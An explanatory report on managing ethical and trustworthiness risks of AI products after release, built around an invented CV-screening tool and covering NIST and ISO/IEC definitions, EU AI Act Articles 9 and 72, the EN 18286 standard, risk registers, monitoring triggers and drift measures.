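# Managing the ethical and trustworthiness risks of AI-enabled products after release

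## What ethical and trustworthiness risks are, and why release does not settle them

Risk management for AI-enabled products means finding how a product could harm or fail people, judging how serious each risk is, and reducing it. Engineers have done similar work for decades on machinery, toys and medical devices. AI complicates this work because a product that ranks people or makes decisions about them can wrong them without injuring anyone. It may discriminate, deceive, invade people's privacy or deny them a fair chance to object. Its behaviour also depends on data, other companies' software and its users' habits. These all keep changing after release, so earlier test results gradually become less reliable evidence of how the product behaves.

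An ethical risk is the chance that a product wrongs people. A trustworthiness risk is the chance that it fails to meet justified expectations of reliability, safety, security, privacy, fairness, transparency or accountability. The two overlap a good deal.

### The basic vocabulary, with an invented example

In an invented example, a software company sells a CV-screening tool to a logistics firm that receives 4,000 job applications a year. The tool extracts work history and skills from each CV, gives the CV a score from 0 to 100 and sorts the applications by score. Recruiters usually read only the applications above a cut-off.

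| Term | Meaning | In the invented CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled product | A product or service in which an AI system does part of the work, together with its interface, data and instructions for use | The scoring model, the ranked list on the recruiter's screen, the stored CVs and the user guide |
| Provider | The organisation that develops the AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name | The software company |
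| Deployer | The organisation that uses the AI system in its own work | The logistics firm |
| Affected person | Someone whom the output touches, whether or not that person uses the product | An applicant, who never sees the ranked list |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The model scores CVs with employment gaps too low |
| Harm | The injury, loss or wrong itself | A qualified applicant who spent two years caring for a parent loses an interview |
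| Risk | The probability of a harm combined with its severity | 80 applicants a year stand to lose an interview in this way |
| Risk control | A measure that lowers a risk, by design, by a protective mechanism or by information and training | Recruiters reread every CV below the line that has a gap in it |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains once controls are in place | The 20 applicants a year whom the recruiters miss as well |

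The last rows are based on a hypothetical case in which a tenth of the applicants (400 people) have a gap of more than a year, and the model wrongly puts one in five of them (80 people) below the line. If the recruiters who reread those CVs correct three out of four of these errors, 20 people remain wrongly below the line.

Most of these words come from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for writers of safety standards, breaks the probability of harm into three parts: people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a harmful event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the invented tool, exposure is the number of applicants with gaps, and the harmful event is a score that is too low. Limiting the harm depends on whether someone checks the score again or the applicant can ask for a second check. A working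 appeal route therefore lowers the risk itself, which makes it part of the safety work.

The guide's definition of harm fits AI less well. It covers injury or damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment, but not the loss of a job interview. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the EU's AI Act, unlike other product safety rules, also protects against adverse effects on fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026) keeps the old formula of probability and severity and applies it to health, safety and fundamental rights. That seems right, though it makes severity harder to grade. Doctors have scales for a broken wrist, but there is no comparable scale for the harm to an applicant whom a machine passed over because she looked after her father.

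The draft also takes its definitions of provider and deployer from the AI Act, and warns that a deployer can count as a provider in certain circumstances. If the logistics firm put its own name on the invented tool and sold it to other hauliers, the firm would fit the definition of a provider.

### What NIST and ISO/IEC mean by trustworthiness

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The definition is probably this broad because of how it was written. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the two bodies' joint committee for information technology, a working group collected contributions from many sources and distilled what they had in common. "Verifiable" means that a provider must be able to measure the quality in question or demonstrate it with objective evidence. A promise of unbiased hiring, for example,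 is not enough unless somebody can check it. The specification gives fifteen example characteristics, including accuracy, privacy, security and usability. Fairness is not one of them, but users may add it.

The definition does not specify whose expectations take priority. The ISO/IEC vocabulary for AI, as quoted by Holistic AI, a vendor of AI governance services, defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it, or perceive themselves to be affected. Recruiters and rejected applicants are therefore both stakeholders, but the recruiter expects a short list by Monday while the applicant expects a careful reading, and a tool may be unable to deliver both. Some expectations also deserve no respect, which is why the definition of trustworthiness risk above includes the word "justified".

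The American account is more concrete. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology released NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 for voluntary use. One chapter of it, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- valid and reliable: it fulfils the requirements of its intended use, and goes on doing so;
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
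- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected changes, or recovers from them;
- accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for the outcomes;
- explainable and interpretable: people can find out how the system reached an output and what the output means;
- privacy-enhanced: it respects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over their data;
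- fair, with harmful bias managed.

Validity and reliability are the foundation, because the other trustworthiness qualities matter little in a system that does not work. Accountability and transparency affect all the others. NIST uses the ISO/IEC definition of reliability, under which a reliable item performs as required "for a given time interval, under given conditions". A claim that a system is reliable therefore no longer applies when the conditions change, even if it was true at the time of the test.

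NIST acknowledges that the characteristics can conflict. For example, to find out whether the invented tool treats ethnic groups alike, the firm needs data on ethnicity, which an employer concerned about privacy may prefer not to hold. Analysis can identify and measure such a trade-off, but it cannot determine which characteristic should take priority, because that depends on values. Even similar scores across every group in the data would not prove that the tool is fair. Its upload page might not work with screen readers, which would keep blind applicants out of the data.

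### Where trustworthiness and ethics come apart

Suppose the logistics firm asks the provider for a second score that predicts how likely an applicant is to join a union. Suppose also that the product is accurate and reliable on new data, secure against intrusion, and transparent enough that applicants are told the score exists, and that anyone can verify that it meets the customer's expectations. Using it would still be wrong, because its purpose is to keep people out of work for exercising a right. Improving its accuracy would increase the harm by shutting out more union members.

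Such a product may not meet the definitions of trustworthiness, because fairness is on NIST's list and applicants are among ISO/IEC's stakeholders. But a fairness check would probably miss the problem, because it compares groups for which the team holds data, and future union members are unlikely to be such a group. NIST also treats purpose as a separate matter. It makes everyone who builds or runs an AI system jointly responsible for determining whether AI is an appropriate tool for the purpose, so a team must answer that question even after checking off all seven characteristics.

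In the reverse case, the provider of the invented tool adds a feature that credits applicants for unpaid work, such as caring for a relative. The aim is hard to fault, but the feature detects such work only under its own heading, and never in a two-column CV. Two people with the same history can therefore get different scores because of how their CVs are laid out. More testing and better software will fix this. Until then, the defect is also an ethical problem, because the provider has told applicants that care work counts and some have relied on that.

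An unreliable product with a decent purpose needs repair, but somebody has to refuse or withdraw a reliable product with a wrong purpose. A team that tracks only error rates after release will notice the two-column problem but miss the union score.

### Risk to people and risk to the organisation

Two documents from 2026 differ on whose risks they address. CEN-CENELEC states that the draft European standard is not for managing risks faced by organisations. The standard covers damage to property, the environment or infrastructure only where it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published in September for departments and other public bodies, defines a risk as a potential future event that affects "your objectives". Its nine categories include financial loss to the organisation, as well as fairness, security, and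 people's ability to contest an output and seek redress. Teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, then multiply the two scores.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes managing risks to an organisation's objectives and addressing risks to individuals as fundamentally different tasks. It finds that international standards have tended towards the first.

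There is still a decent case for the organisation's view, because a risk that nobody states in financial, mission or reputational terms may well get no budget. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft NIST released for comment in October, wants organisations to combine the risk registers of individual systems (regularly updated records of each risk, its controls and its owner) into one picture for the whole enterprise. NIST's bulletin announcing the draft, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), recommends stating the risks in those terms so that executives can compare them with other risks and divide resources sensibly.

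But each view leads a team to watch different things. The 20 applicants a year whom the invented tool and its recruiters both miss do not know what happened to them, so they are unlikely to complain. The firm still fills its vacancies and loses no money. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* gives financial loss, downtime and complaint volumes as examples of impacts that a team can quantify, and all three could be zero here. Someone would have to reread a sample of rejected CVs to find the harm, and the firm has no commercial reason to do that. If the tool crashed for two days in the busiest month and the recruiters had to work overtime to read every CV by hand, the firm would count this as a serious incident, even though applicants with gaps in their CVs might be treated more fairly on those days than usual.

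The British toolkit does consider applicants. Its questions for project teams include whether outputs are discriminatory and whether the people affected can get redress, and a public body may count fair treatment among its objectives, in which case the two views largely agree. But on a common scale, a likely overspend and a likely act of discrimination can both score 12 and so look interchangeable. It is safer to record harm to people and cost to the organisation in separate columns, so that a low score for cost cannot hide a high one for harm.

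Some harm does not show up in any one organisation's records. OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* recommends assessing risks at individual, aggregate and societal levels, because small risks can add up to a larger one. If fifty employers buy the invented tool, a person whose CV layout it cannot read correctly may miss out on fifty interviews. Each employer sees one rejection, and only the provider can see the pattern.

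### From idea to retirement

*Information technology* (2022), ISO/IEC's AI vocabulary, divides the life of an AI system into eight stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. The last four come after deployment, and even retirement carries risk. When the logistics firm in the hypothetical example switches off its tool, the old scores may stay in its applicant files, where a recruiter can still sort by them a year later.

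EU law requires providers of high-risk systems to keep managing risk through all of these stages. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* gives the practical reason, which is that AI systems keep changing, so there is no "final version" to validate against. The toolkit traces new risks to changes in data inputs, model updates, the context of use and outside factors. For the invented tool, these could look as follows.

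Residual risk can grow after release because users and uses change. In its second year with the tool, the logistics firm opens a programme for people returning to work after caring for relatives, and runs their applications through the same screen. The total stays at 4,000, but the number of applicants with gaps rises from 400 to 1,200. At the old error rates, the model now wrongly puts 240 of them below the line, and after the recruiters' second look 60 people lose an interview, up from 20. The residual risk has tripled without any change to the software. This assumes that recruiters stay as careful with three times as much to reread, which is optimistic.

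Data also change. Applicants start to write their CVs with chatbots, and phrases that used to set strong candidates apart appear in nearly every application. A change in the inputs, or in how they relate to outcomes, is called drift, and it makes earlier test results unreliable.

The model may change without the deployer's knowledge. Suppose the provider of the invented tool rents a language model from another company to extract job titles. That company then withdraws the version in use and replaces it with one that classifies "shift lead" as clerical work. The recruiters' screen looks the same, so it doesn't show them that the model has changed.

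Finally, law and social expectations change. ISO/IEC defines tolerable risk by "the current values of society", so a residual risk that was tolerable at release can become intolerable even if the product stays the same. Official guidance changes too, and not always towards stricter demands. The online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) carries a notice that a revision is in progress, and that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Meanwhile, European standards bodies are making fundamental rights part of product safety. A provider that sold the invented tool in both the United States and Europe would have to keep up with the changes in each.

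## What makes risk management continuous

Each of these changes is a reason to look at the product again. The case for doing so throughout a product's life, and not only before release, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Tests before release cannot cover everything that happens in real use.
2. The conditions of use change after release.
3. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on those conditions.
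4. So an approval given at release expires.

Tests before release can miss faults partly because some faults are too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose the provider of the invented CV-screening tool tests it on 1,000 CVs, and one CV in every 1,000 has a layout that makes the tool lose the applicant's last job. If the test CVs are a fair sample, the chance that none of them has that layout is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The provider would then release the tool without having found the fault, and the tool would misread the CVs of about four applicants a year at the logistics firm, or about 200 a year across fifty employers of the same size. When a test of 1,000 CVs finds no faults, the provider can be 95% confident only that the true fault rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which could still mean about 12 misread CVs a year at this one firm.

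Other failures arise only when people use the product. A recruiter who has seen 500 sensible scores may stop reading the CVs behind them, and no test of the software will reveal that. A provider can test its product in real conditions before release, but CEN-CENELEC defines such testing as temporary in its draft risk management standard, and a trial may well end before habits form.

The returners' programme, the chatbot-written CVs and the supplier's new model are all examples of changing conditions. The returners' programme also shows why the acceptability of a risk changes with conditions. It raised the number of people who lose an interview from 20 a year to 60, and somebody who approved a system that affected 20 people has not approved one that affects 60.

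The conclusion is slightly too strong, because the premises show that an approval can stop being justified without anyone noticing, but not that this happens after a year, or ever. The firm judged the residual risk acceptable as long as about 400 applicants a year have gaps in their CVs and recruiters reread those CVs. Somebody has to check that these conditions still hold, and the firm cannot leave this to the applicants, who don't know what the tool did to them. An expiry date on the approval is a practical way to make sure the check happens.

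### A frozen product in a stable setting

The argument for continuous risk management looks weakest when the product never changes and its setting hardly changes. This would be the case if the logistics firm ran a frozen version of the tool on its own computers, hired only warehouse staff, kept the same application form and two recruiters, and drew the same mix of applicants every year.

In that case, changing conditions give no reason for a review, but incomplete testing still does, at least for a while. After four years the tool has scored 16,000 CVs. If careful checks of all of them found no fault of a given kind, the calculation that earlier gave an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 now gives about 3 in 16,000, which is less than one person a year at this firm. The case for a review therefore weakens with experience, but only if somebody has been checking, because years of unchecked use are little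 evidence that the tool works properly.

Even the frozen product needs a small amount of monitoring, because the firm has to count its applicants to know that they are still the same.

Continuous risk management means a standing duty to check, but the amount of checking can vary with the risk. For the frozen tool, a yearly count of applicants and a look through the complaints might be enough. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October 2025 draft of a European standard on quality management for AI providers, states that monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks, particularly the residual risk. Proportionate checking limits spending and also protects applicants' privacy. The firm has to keep rejected CVs to reread a sample of them, so excessive checking means storing personal data unnecessarily.

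A small provider may run a simpler risk management process, but only up to a point, because a wrongful rejection is just as serious for the applicant when the provider has few staff.

Promising to monitor a product after release probably tempts some providers to release it too early. The argument above does not justify doing so, because monitoring finds harm only after somebody has suffered it. Monitoring supplements testing by finding faults that testing misses.

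### The working parts

A monitoring plan specifies in advance what the provider will watch, where the information will come from and who will look at it. The draft of EN 18286 lists deployers and end users, the system's own logs, regulators, and complaints and serious incidents as sources. It also requires providers to track whether their risk controls work, using evidence that includes feedback from affected persons. For the invented tool, this means checking whether recruiters really reread the CVs with gaps, rather than assuming they do.

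A provider often cannot see its product in use because it runs on a customer's premises. The provider then has to put monitoring requirements into the instructions for use, if they are necessary to reduce risk. Providers can also lack information from their suppliers. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with an Italian bank's software and compliance teams on a recruitment system that uses another company's general-purpose model to read, score and shortlist applications. They turned the AI Act's requirements into a checklist of questions for providers, and found that a provider may struggle to get the technical information it needs to answer them, both before and after release. If a monitoring plan relies on the supplier announcing model changes, its reliability depends on what the contract requires the supplier to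 announce.

Each entry in the risk register has a next review date and a named owner, who is accountable for the risk and has the authority to act on it. At each planned review, the owner compares the entry with what monitoring has found and decides whether the risk is still acceptable.

A trigger is an event or measured value that obliges the owner to reassess before that date. The draft standard asks providers to define what counts as a breach of their quality objectives, and its categories work well as triggers too:

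- a single event, such as an applicant who proves that the tool read her CV as somebody else's;
- several events within a set period, such as five similar complaints in a month;
- a gradual shift, such as scores for older applicants that slide over half a year;
- a value outside a set range, such as an unusual number of applicants with gaps.

Finally, the process has to return to risk identification. A team that only updates the figures in its existing entries will miss any risk that has no entry. So after a trigger and at each planned review, somebody has to ask again what could go wrong with the product as people now use it.

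### One register entry over eighteen months

The entry below is for the invented tool and covers applicants whose CVs have a gap of more than a year. The owner accepts the risk at release on condition that no more than 30 people a year miss out on an interview because of it. This limit is also invented, and how to set one is a separate question. At each June review, someone outside the recruitment team rereads every rejected CV with a gap.

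| When | What the team learns | People who wrongly lose an interview, per year | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, January of year 1 | About 400 applicants a year have gaps | 20, estimated | Accepts the risk, plans a review every June, and sets a trigger at more than 50 such applicants in one month |
| Planned review, end of June, year 1 | The rereading finds 11 mistakes in six months | 22 | Changes nothing |
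| Trigger, end of February, year 2 | 100 applicants with gaps arrive in one month, after the returners' programme opens | 60, estimated | Adds a control (a second recruiter rereads every rejected CV with a gap) and raises the trigger to 130 such applicants in one month |
| Planned review, end of June, year 2 | The rereading finds 12 mistakes since the start of March | 36 | Hides the first recruiter's verdict from the second, and checks again after one month |

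In an ordinary month about 33 applicants have gaps, typically give or take about six, so chance alone would rarely set off a trigger at 50. The programme set off the trigger in its first month. If the owner had waited for the June review, about 20 people would have missed out on an interview between March and June under the old arrangements, instead of the 12 who did.

The owner had hoped for five. A second reading by an equally careful recruiter should have caught three out of four of the remaining mistakes, cutting the yearly figure from 60 to 15. But the second recruiter could see the first one's verdict and mostly agreed with it. The control had looked adequate in February but left the risk above the limit. Only the planned review revealed this, because the trigger counts applicants, not mistakes.

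In the February reassessment, the team also returns to risk identification. The owner asks what else is different about the new applicants and learns that many have forklift certificates that lapsed while they were at home. The tool treats a lapsed certificate as no certificate, even though the firm pays for renewals. The team gives this risk a separate entry because it concerns certificates rather than the gaps themselves.

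### What Articles 9 and 72 require

EU law makes this kind of work compulsory for providers of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes systems for analysing and filtering job applications. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" that runs through the system's entire lifecycle, with regular systematic review and updating. The process has four steps:

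- (a) identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
- (b) estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- (c) evaluate other risks that may arise, on the basis of data from post-market monitoring;
- (d) adopt appropriate and targeted measures against the risks identified under point (a).

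The measures must reduce each residual risk, and the overall residual risk, to a level that the provider judges acceptable. Providers must first reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Article 9 sets no interval for the reviews. It requires tests before release, against metrics and thresholds that the provider has set beforehand, but it doesn't expressly require the provider to repeat the tests later, which leaves much of the checking after release to monitoring.

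Article 72 governs the monitoring that feeds point (c). The *Article 72* page of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, shows the 2026 wording alongside the text it replaced. A provider must set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. It must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout that system's lifetime, from deployers or other sources. It uses these data to evaluate whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which for the invented tool could well include the chatbots applicants use to write their CVs. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement deployers such as the police, so the provider of a policing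 tool may never see some of the data on its performance.

Monitoring after release must follow a written plan, which forms part of the product's technical documentation. Providers that already run monitoring under other EU product legislation, and financial institutions that have their own rules on internal governance, may add the AI elements to their existing arrangements if the result protects people equally well.

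### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives delays as one reason for amending the AI Act. Technical standards and the national bodies that assess products were not ready on time, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The duties for high-risk systems in listed areas such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. AI systems that are part of products covered by EU safety legislation, such as machinery, have until 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, therefore shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

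Under the old text, the Commission had to adopt an implementing act by 2 February 2026, with a template for the monitoring plan and a list of elements every plan must include. It now has to adopt guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Guidance doesn't bind providers as an implementing act would, so they gain freedom but lose some certainty about what will satisfy a regulator. If the Commission publishes the template on the last possible day, the provider of a recruitment tool will have three months before its own deadline. Waiting for the template would be unwise, because Article 72 itself requires providers to have a plan.

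Two smaller amendments also affect monitoring. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new Article 17(2), which scales a provider's quality management to the size of its organisation but requires the same rigour and level of protection from all providers. A new Article 4a lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Until now, the Act allowed only providers to do this. The logistics firm could use such data to check its own shortlists, under strict conditions on security, access and deletion, but Article 4a does not require it to.

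### Two gaps in Article 9

Article 9(3) limits Article 9 to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce or remove through development, design or adequate technical information. Many risks that appear after release meet this condition. Suppose the logistics firm dismisses one of its recruiters and nobody has time to reread CVs. The provider cannot hire a replacement, but it can change the tool to keep each CV with a gap on the list until somebody has opened it.

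Some other risks probably fall outside Article 9. If every large employer in a region buys the same hiring tool, an applicant whom it assesses wrongly has nowhere else to apply. Better software would reduce errors, but the region would still depend on a single product. That dependence is a risk to people, and the provider's monitoring could well reveal it, but Article 9 gives the provider no clear duty to address it.

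However, a provider has to examine a risk before deciding that it falls outside Article 9(3). So it makes sense to enter every risk in the register first, and to record the reason if the provider then concludes that the solution lies with somebody else. Otherwise the employers or the public authority who could act on the risk may never hear of it.

The other gap is between the steps. Point (d) requires measures against risks identified under point (a), but risks found through monitoring fall under point (c). On a literal reading, a provider would have to evaluate a risk it discovers after release but would not have to address it.

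This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text. The process is iterative, so a risk that monitoring has revealed is a known risk the next time the provider carries out point (a). Article 9(5) also requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as technically feasible, the risks identified and evaluated under paragraph 2, which covers all four points. And the Act defines post-market monitoring by its purpose of finding where immediate corrective or preventive action is needed.

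Misuse can fall outside point (a), which covers only intended use. If the logistics firm started using old scores to decide which employees to dismiss, the provider would never identify that risk under point (a), however often it repeated the process. The provider's duty to act would depend on Article 9(5) and on the requirement that the overall residual risk be acceptable. Whether those create a duty is arguable, so it is safer to give every finding under point (c) an owner and a decision immediately rather than at the next review.

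### What the European standards add

The draft of EN 18286 deals with new risks more directly than the Act does. It requires providers to have procedures to identify and act on new and emerging risks whenever monitoring, complaints or incident reports suggest that a risk exceeds an acceptable level. Providers must review each system repeatedly, from the day it goes on the market until nobody uses it any more. When they notice a change, they must look for gaps in their monitoring and for risks that they had not documented and accepted at the last conformity assessment.

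The draft also sets out what to do when something does not meet a requirement. The provider contains the problem, works out how far it extends and whether its other AI systems share it, finds the cause, corrects it, and then reviews whether the correction worked. In the invented case, the firm discovers during that review that its second recruiter was agreeing with the first. The provider also holds planned reviews of the quality management system, and an extra one if the investigation of a serious incident shows that the quality management system is inadequate.

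CEN-CENELEC adopted the final version, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026, according to the Digital Policy Alert database. The standard became applicable on 14 October, after Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 appeared in the EU's Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's citation in the journal on 19 October.

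Citing a standard in the Official Journal can create a presumption of conformity, which means a regulator has to assume that a product that follows the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The text of the Act gives no such presumption for Article 72, which is in Chapter IX. Article 40 attaches it to the requirements for high-risk systems in Section 2 of Chapter III, which includes Article 9. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request further standards for Sections 2 and 3 of the same chapter. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard mainly as a route to compliance with Article 17, on quality management. A provider that follows it will have useful evidence about its monitoring but may still have to show a regulator that the monitoring meets Article 72.

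The companion standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18228, is at an earlier stage and was open for public comment in Germany until 11 November 2026. Its clause 12 divides the work before and after release into collecting information, reviewing it and taking action, so an explicit action step follows the discovery of a new risk. The draft defines the period after release broadly, giving installation, maintenance, repair, modification and decommissioning as examples alongside ordinary use. The provider's risk management should therefore also cover the old scores still in the logistics firm's files after it switches off the tool.

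### Duties outside the AI Act

Other instruments describe much the same cycle, but they differ in whom they bind and what happens if an organisation ignores them.

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, is voluntary, although a customer can require it in a contract. CEN-CENELEC notes in the draft European standard that its procedure for correcting failures comes from ISO/IEC 42001. An organisation that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 has to react to a failure, look for its cause and for similar cases, and check whether the remedy worked. A failure here means a departure from the management system's requirements, so if the logistics firm's own rules don't mention applicants with gaps, the firm can follow the procedure faithfully and never look at them.

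NIST's framework is voluntary too. Manage, one of its four functions, calls for post-deployment monitoring plans that cover user feedback, appeals, incident response and system retirement. It also calls for a way to switch off a system whose results no longer fit its intended use. The framework describes the work more completely than Article 72 does, but it leaves organisations to decide how much of it to do.

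The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, governs how federal agencies use AI. For "high-impact" uses, those that seriously affect people's rights or safety, agencies must monitor performance and adverse effects for as long as they use the system. If a use does not meet the memorandum's minimum practices, the agency must stop it unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Article 9 of the EU AI Act has no equally explicit rule, but its requirement that residual risk be acceptable implies something similar.

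The OECD's 2026 due diligence guidance for AI is addressed to companies and is not binding. It applies an approach the OECD developed for supply chains and labour conditions, in which a company tracks whether its measures work, reports the results, and helps to put right any harm it caused. Putting harm right is the main addition to Article 9, which a provider can satisfy by correcting its software for future applicants without doing anything for the 12 people who have already lost their interviews.

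### How far practice matches

Evidence on how many organisations do this is patchy, and the figures measure rather different things.

Many hospitals use software that predicts which patients will deteriorate or miss an appointment. Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of hospitals in the United States. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and most of those got them from the supplier of their electronic health records. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked for bias.

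Well over a third of these hospitals had not checked whether the model was accurate for their own patients, and more than half had not checked whether it treated groups of patients differently. These figures somewhat overstate how many hospitals check continuously, because a single local check before the model goes live is enough to count. However, the figures are for 2023, and hospitals may have improved since then.

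In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies that build the most capable AI models. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The policies cover catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, rather than unfair hiring, but the risk management steps are the same, and two of the criteria directly concern risks discovered after release.

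One criterion is whether the company describes a process for spotting new kinds of risk in models already in use. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less, and Meta and Cohere scored highest, at 50%. The other is whether the company adds newly discovered risks to its risk models, which is the return to risk identification described above. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less. Meta scored 75% because its policy provides for adding entirely new areas of risk and designing tests for them. But this process starts late, only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, so a model that helps with half of an attack would not trigger it.

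The companies did somewhat better on planned reviews, though seven of the twelve still scored 10% or less for committing to a regular evaluation schedule. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90%. Its policy calls for an evaluation every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold, which combines a planned review with a trigger. Only two companies scored above 10% on monitoring outside changes, such as attackers becoming more skilled. The rest mostly track what their models can do.

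Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' written policies, and actual practice can be better or worse. A firm may do careful work that it does not publish, or it may not do what it promised. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without an accompanying report on test results, although its policy had promised to share them. Some of the policies have also changed since then. The assessment of Anthropic used the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

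## Measuring ethical risks in a product in use

To notice that an ethical risk is growing, a team first has to decide which signs would show it. Most companies already count errors and downtime, but the risk that a tool is unfair to older applicants is harder to measure. The team has to decide which applicants to compare, what evidence to use, and how large a difference calls for action.

### From a written concern to a measurement

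The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published a method for measuring a product's ethical risks in its *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023). The team describes each risk in a written "statement of concern" and keeps these statements from the first idea to the product's retirement. According to CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a statement can be as short as one or two sentences. The team estimates the impact and likelihood of each concern, gives it a priority and proposes ways to reduce it. CDAO also asks the team to decide before development starts how it will assess each statement, with benchmarks for success and failure. Once the product is in use, the team updates the statements on a regular schedule.

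One of CDAO's *examples of statements of concern* is that sensitive data about people might leak while a team develops or uses the system. To measure this, the team uses software to track the risk that somebody could re-identify people in the data. Other examples have no numerical measure. For the concern that new behaviour will emerge after release, CDAO suggests using software to detect it, having people watch for it, and assessing the risk of each instance.

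The department has since moved away from this approach. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that the January 2026 strategy does not mention ethical AI use and casts suspicion on the idea of responsible AI. The method is still useful for hiring tools as well as military ones.

For the invented CV-screening tool, a full entry has seven parts. The thresholds below are invented too.

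| | Unfairness | Privacy intrusion | Misleading output | Excessive reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written concern | The tool may rank older applicants below equally qualified younger ones | Rejected CVs may stay on file after the deletion date | The tool may show recruiters a work history that differs from the CV | Recruiters may trust scores without reading the CVs |
| Affected group | Applicants aged 50 or over | All rejected applicants | Applicants with unusual CV layouts | Applicants whom the tool scores too low |
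| Indicator | Their selection rate divided by that of younger applicants | CVs on file past the deletion date | Extracted jobs or dates that do not match the CV | Planted errors that recruiters miss |
| Data source | Scores, plus ages from the application form | Storage logs | 200 random CVs, checked by hand | 20 invented CVs with wrong scores |
| Threshold | Below 0.8, with a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors | One CV | More than 4 wrong extracts | More than 5 missed errors |
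| Frequency | Monthly | Weekly | Monthly, and after each model change | Every three months |
| Response | Reread a sample of rejected CVs within two weeks | Delete the CV and find out who opened it | Hide the extracts until somebody has found the cause | Hide scores until recruiters have read the CV |

The privacy column needs no statistics, because each late deletion is a failure recorded in the logs. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a training text on AI and personal data, adds checks on the model itself. A team can scan outputs for personal details, or simulate an attack to see whether an outsider could find out whose data trained the model.

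Users' reliance on a tool is harder to observe. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists override rates and users' response times among the indicators for hospitals to track. But if recruiters overrule only 1% of the tool's scores, either the scores are good or nobody is checking them. To find out which, testers can add invented CVs with wrong scores and see whether recruiters correct them. Because the CVs are invented, no real applicant loses an interview. Recruiters should know that these tests take place, but not which CVs are invented.

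The unfairness indicator does not quite match its concern, which is about equally qualified applicants, because selection rates do not take qualifications into account. The provider accepts this because it can calculate selection rates every month, whereas judging 2,000 people's qualifications would take far longer.

### Drift, falling performance and widening gaps

Several different things can go wrong with the tool after release, and an indicator for one may show nothing about the others.

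Drift can affect the inputs alone, as when the returners' programme raised the share of applicants with long CV gaps from 10% to 30%. A common measure of this drift is the population stability index. To calculate it, a team multiplies the change in each category's share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, then adds up the results. Here that gives 0.2 × ln(3) + (−0.2) × ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.27. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a value above 0.25 is a large shift.

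Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and it can happen even when the inputs look the same. Suppose the logistics firm automates its warehouse. Applicants send the same kinds of CVs as before, but forklift experience no longer predicts who will do the job well. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* notes that such changes can be gradual or abrupt, as when a new medical treatment alters outcomes.

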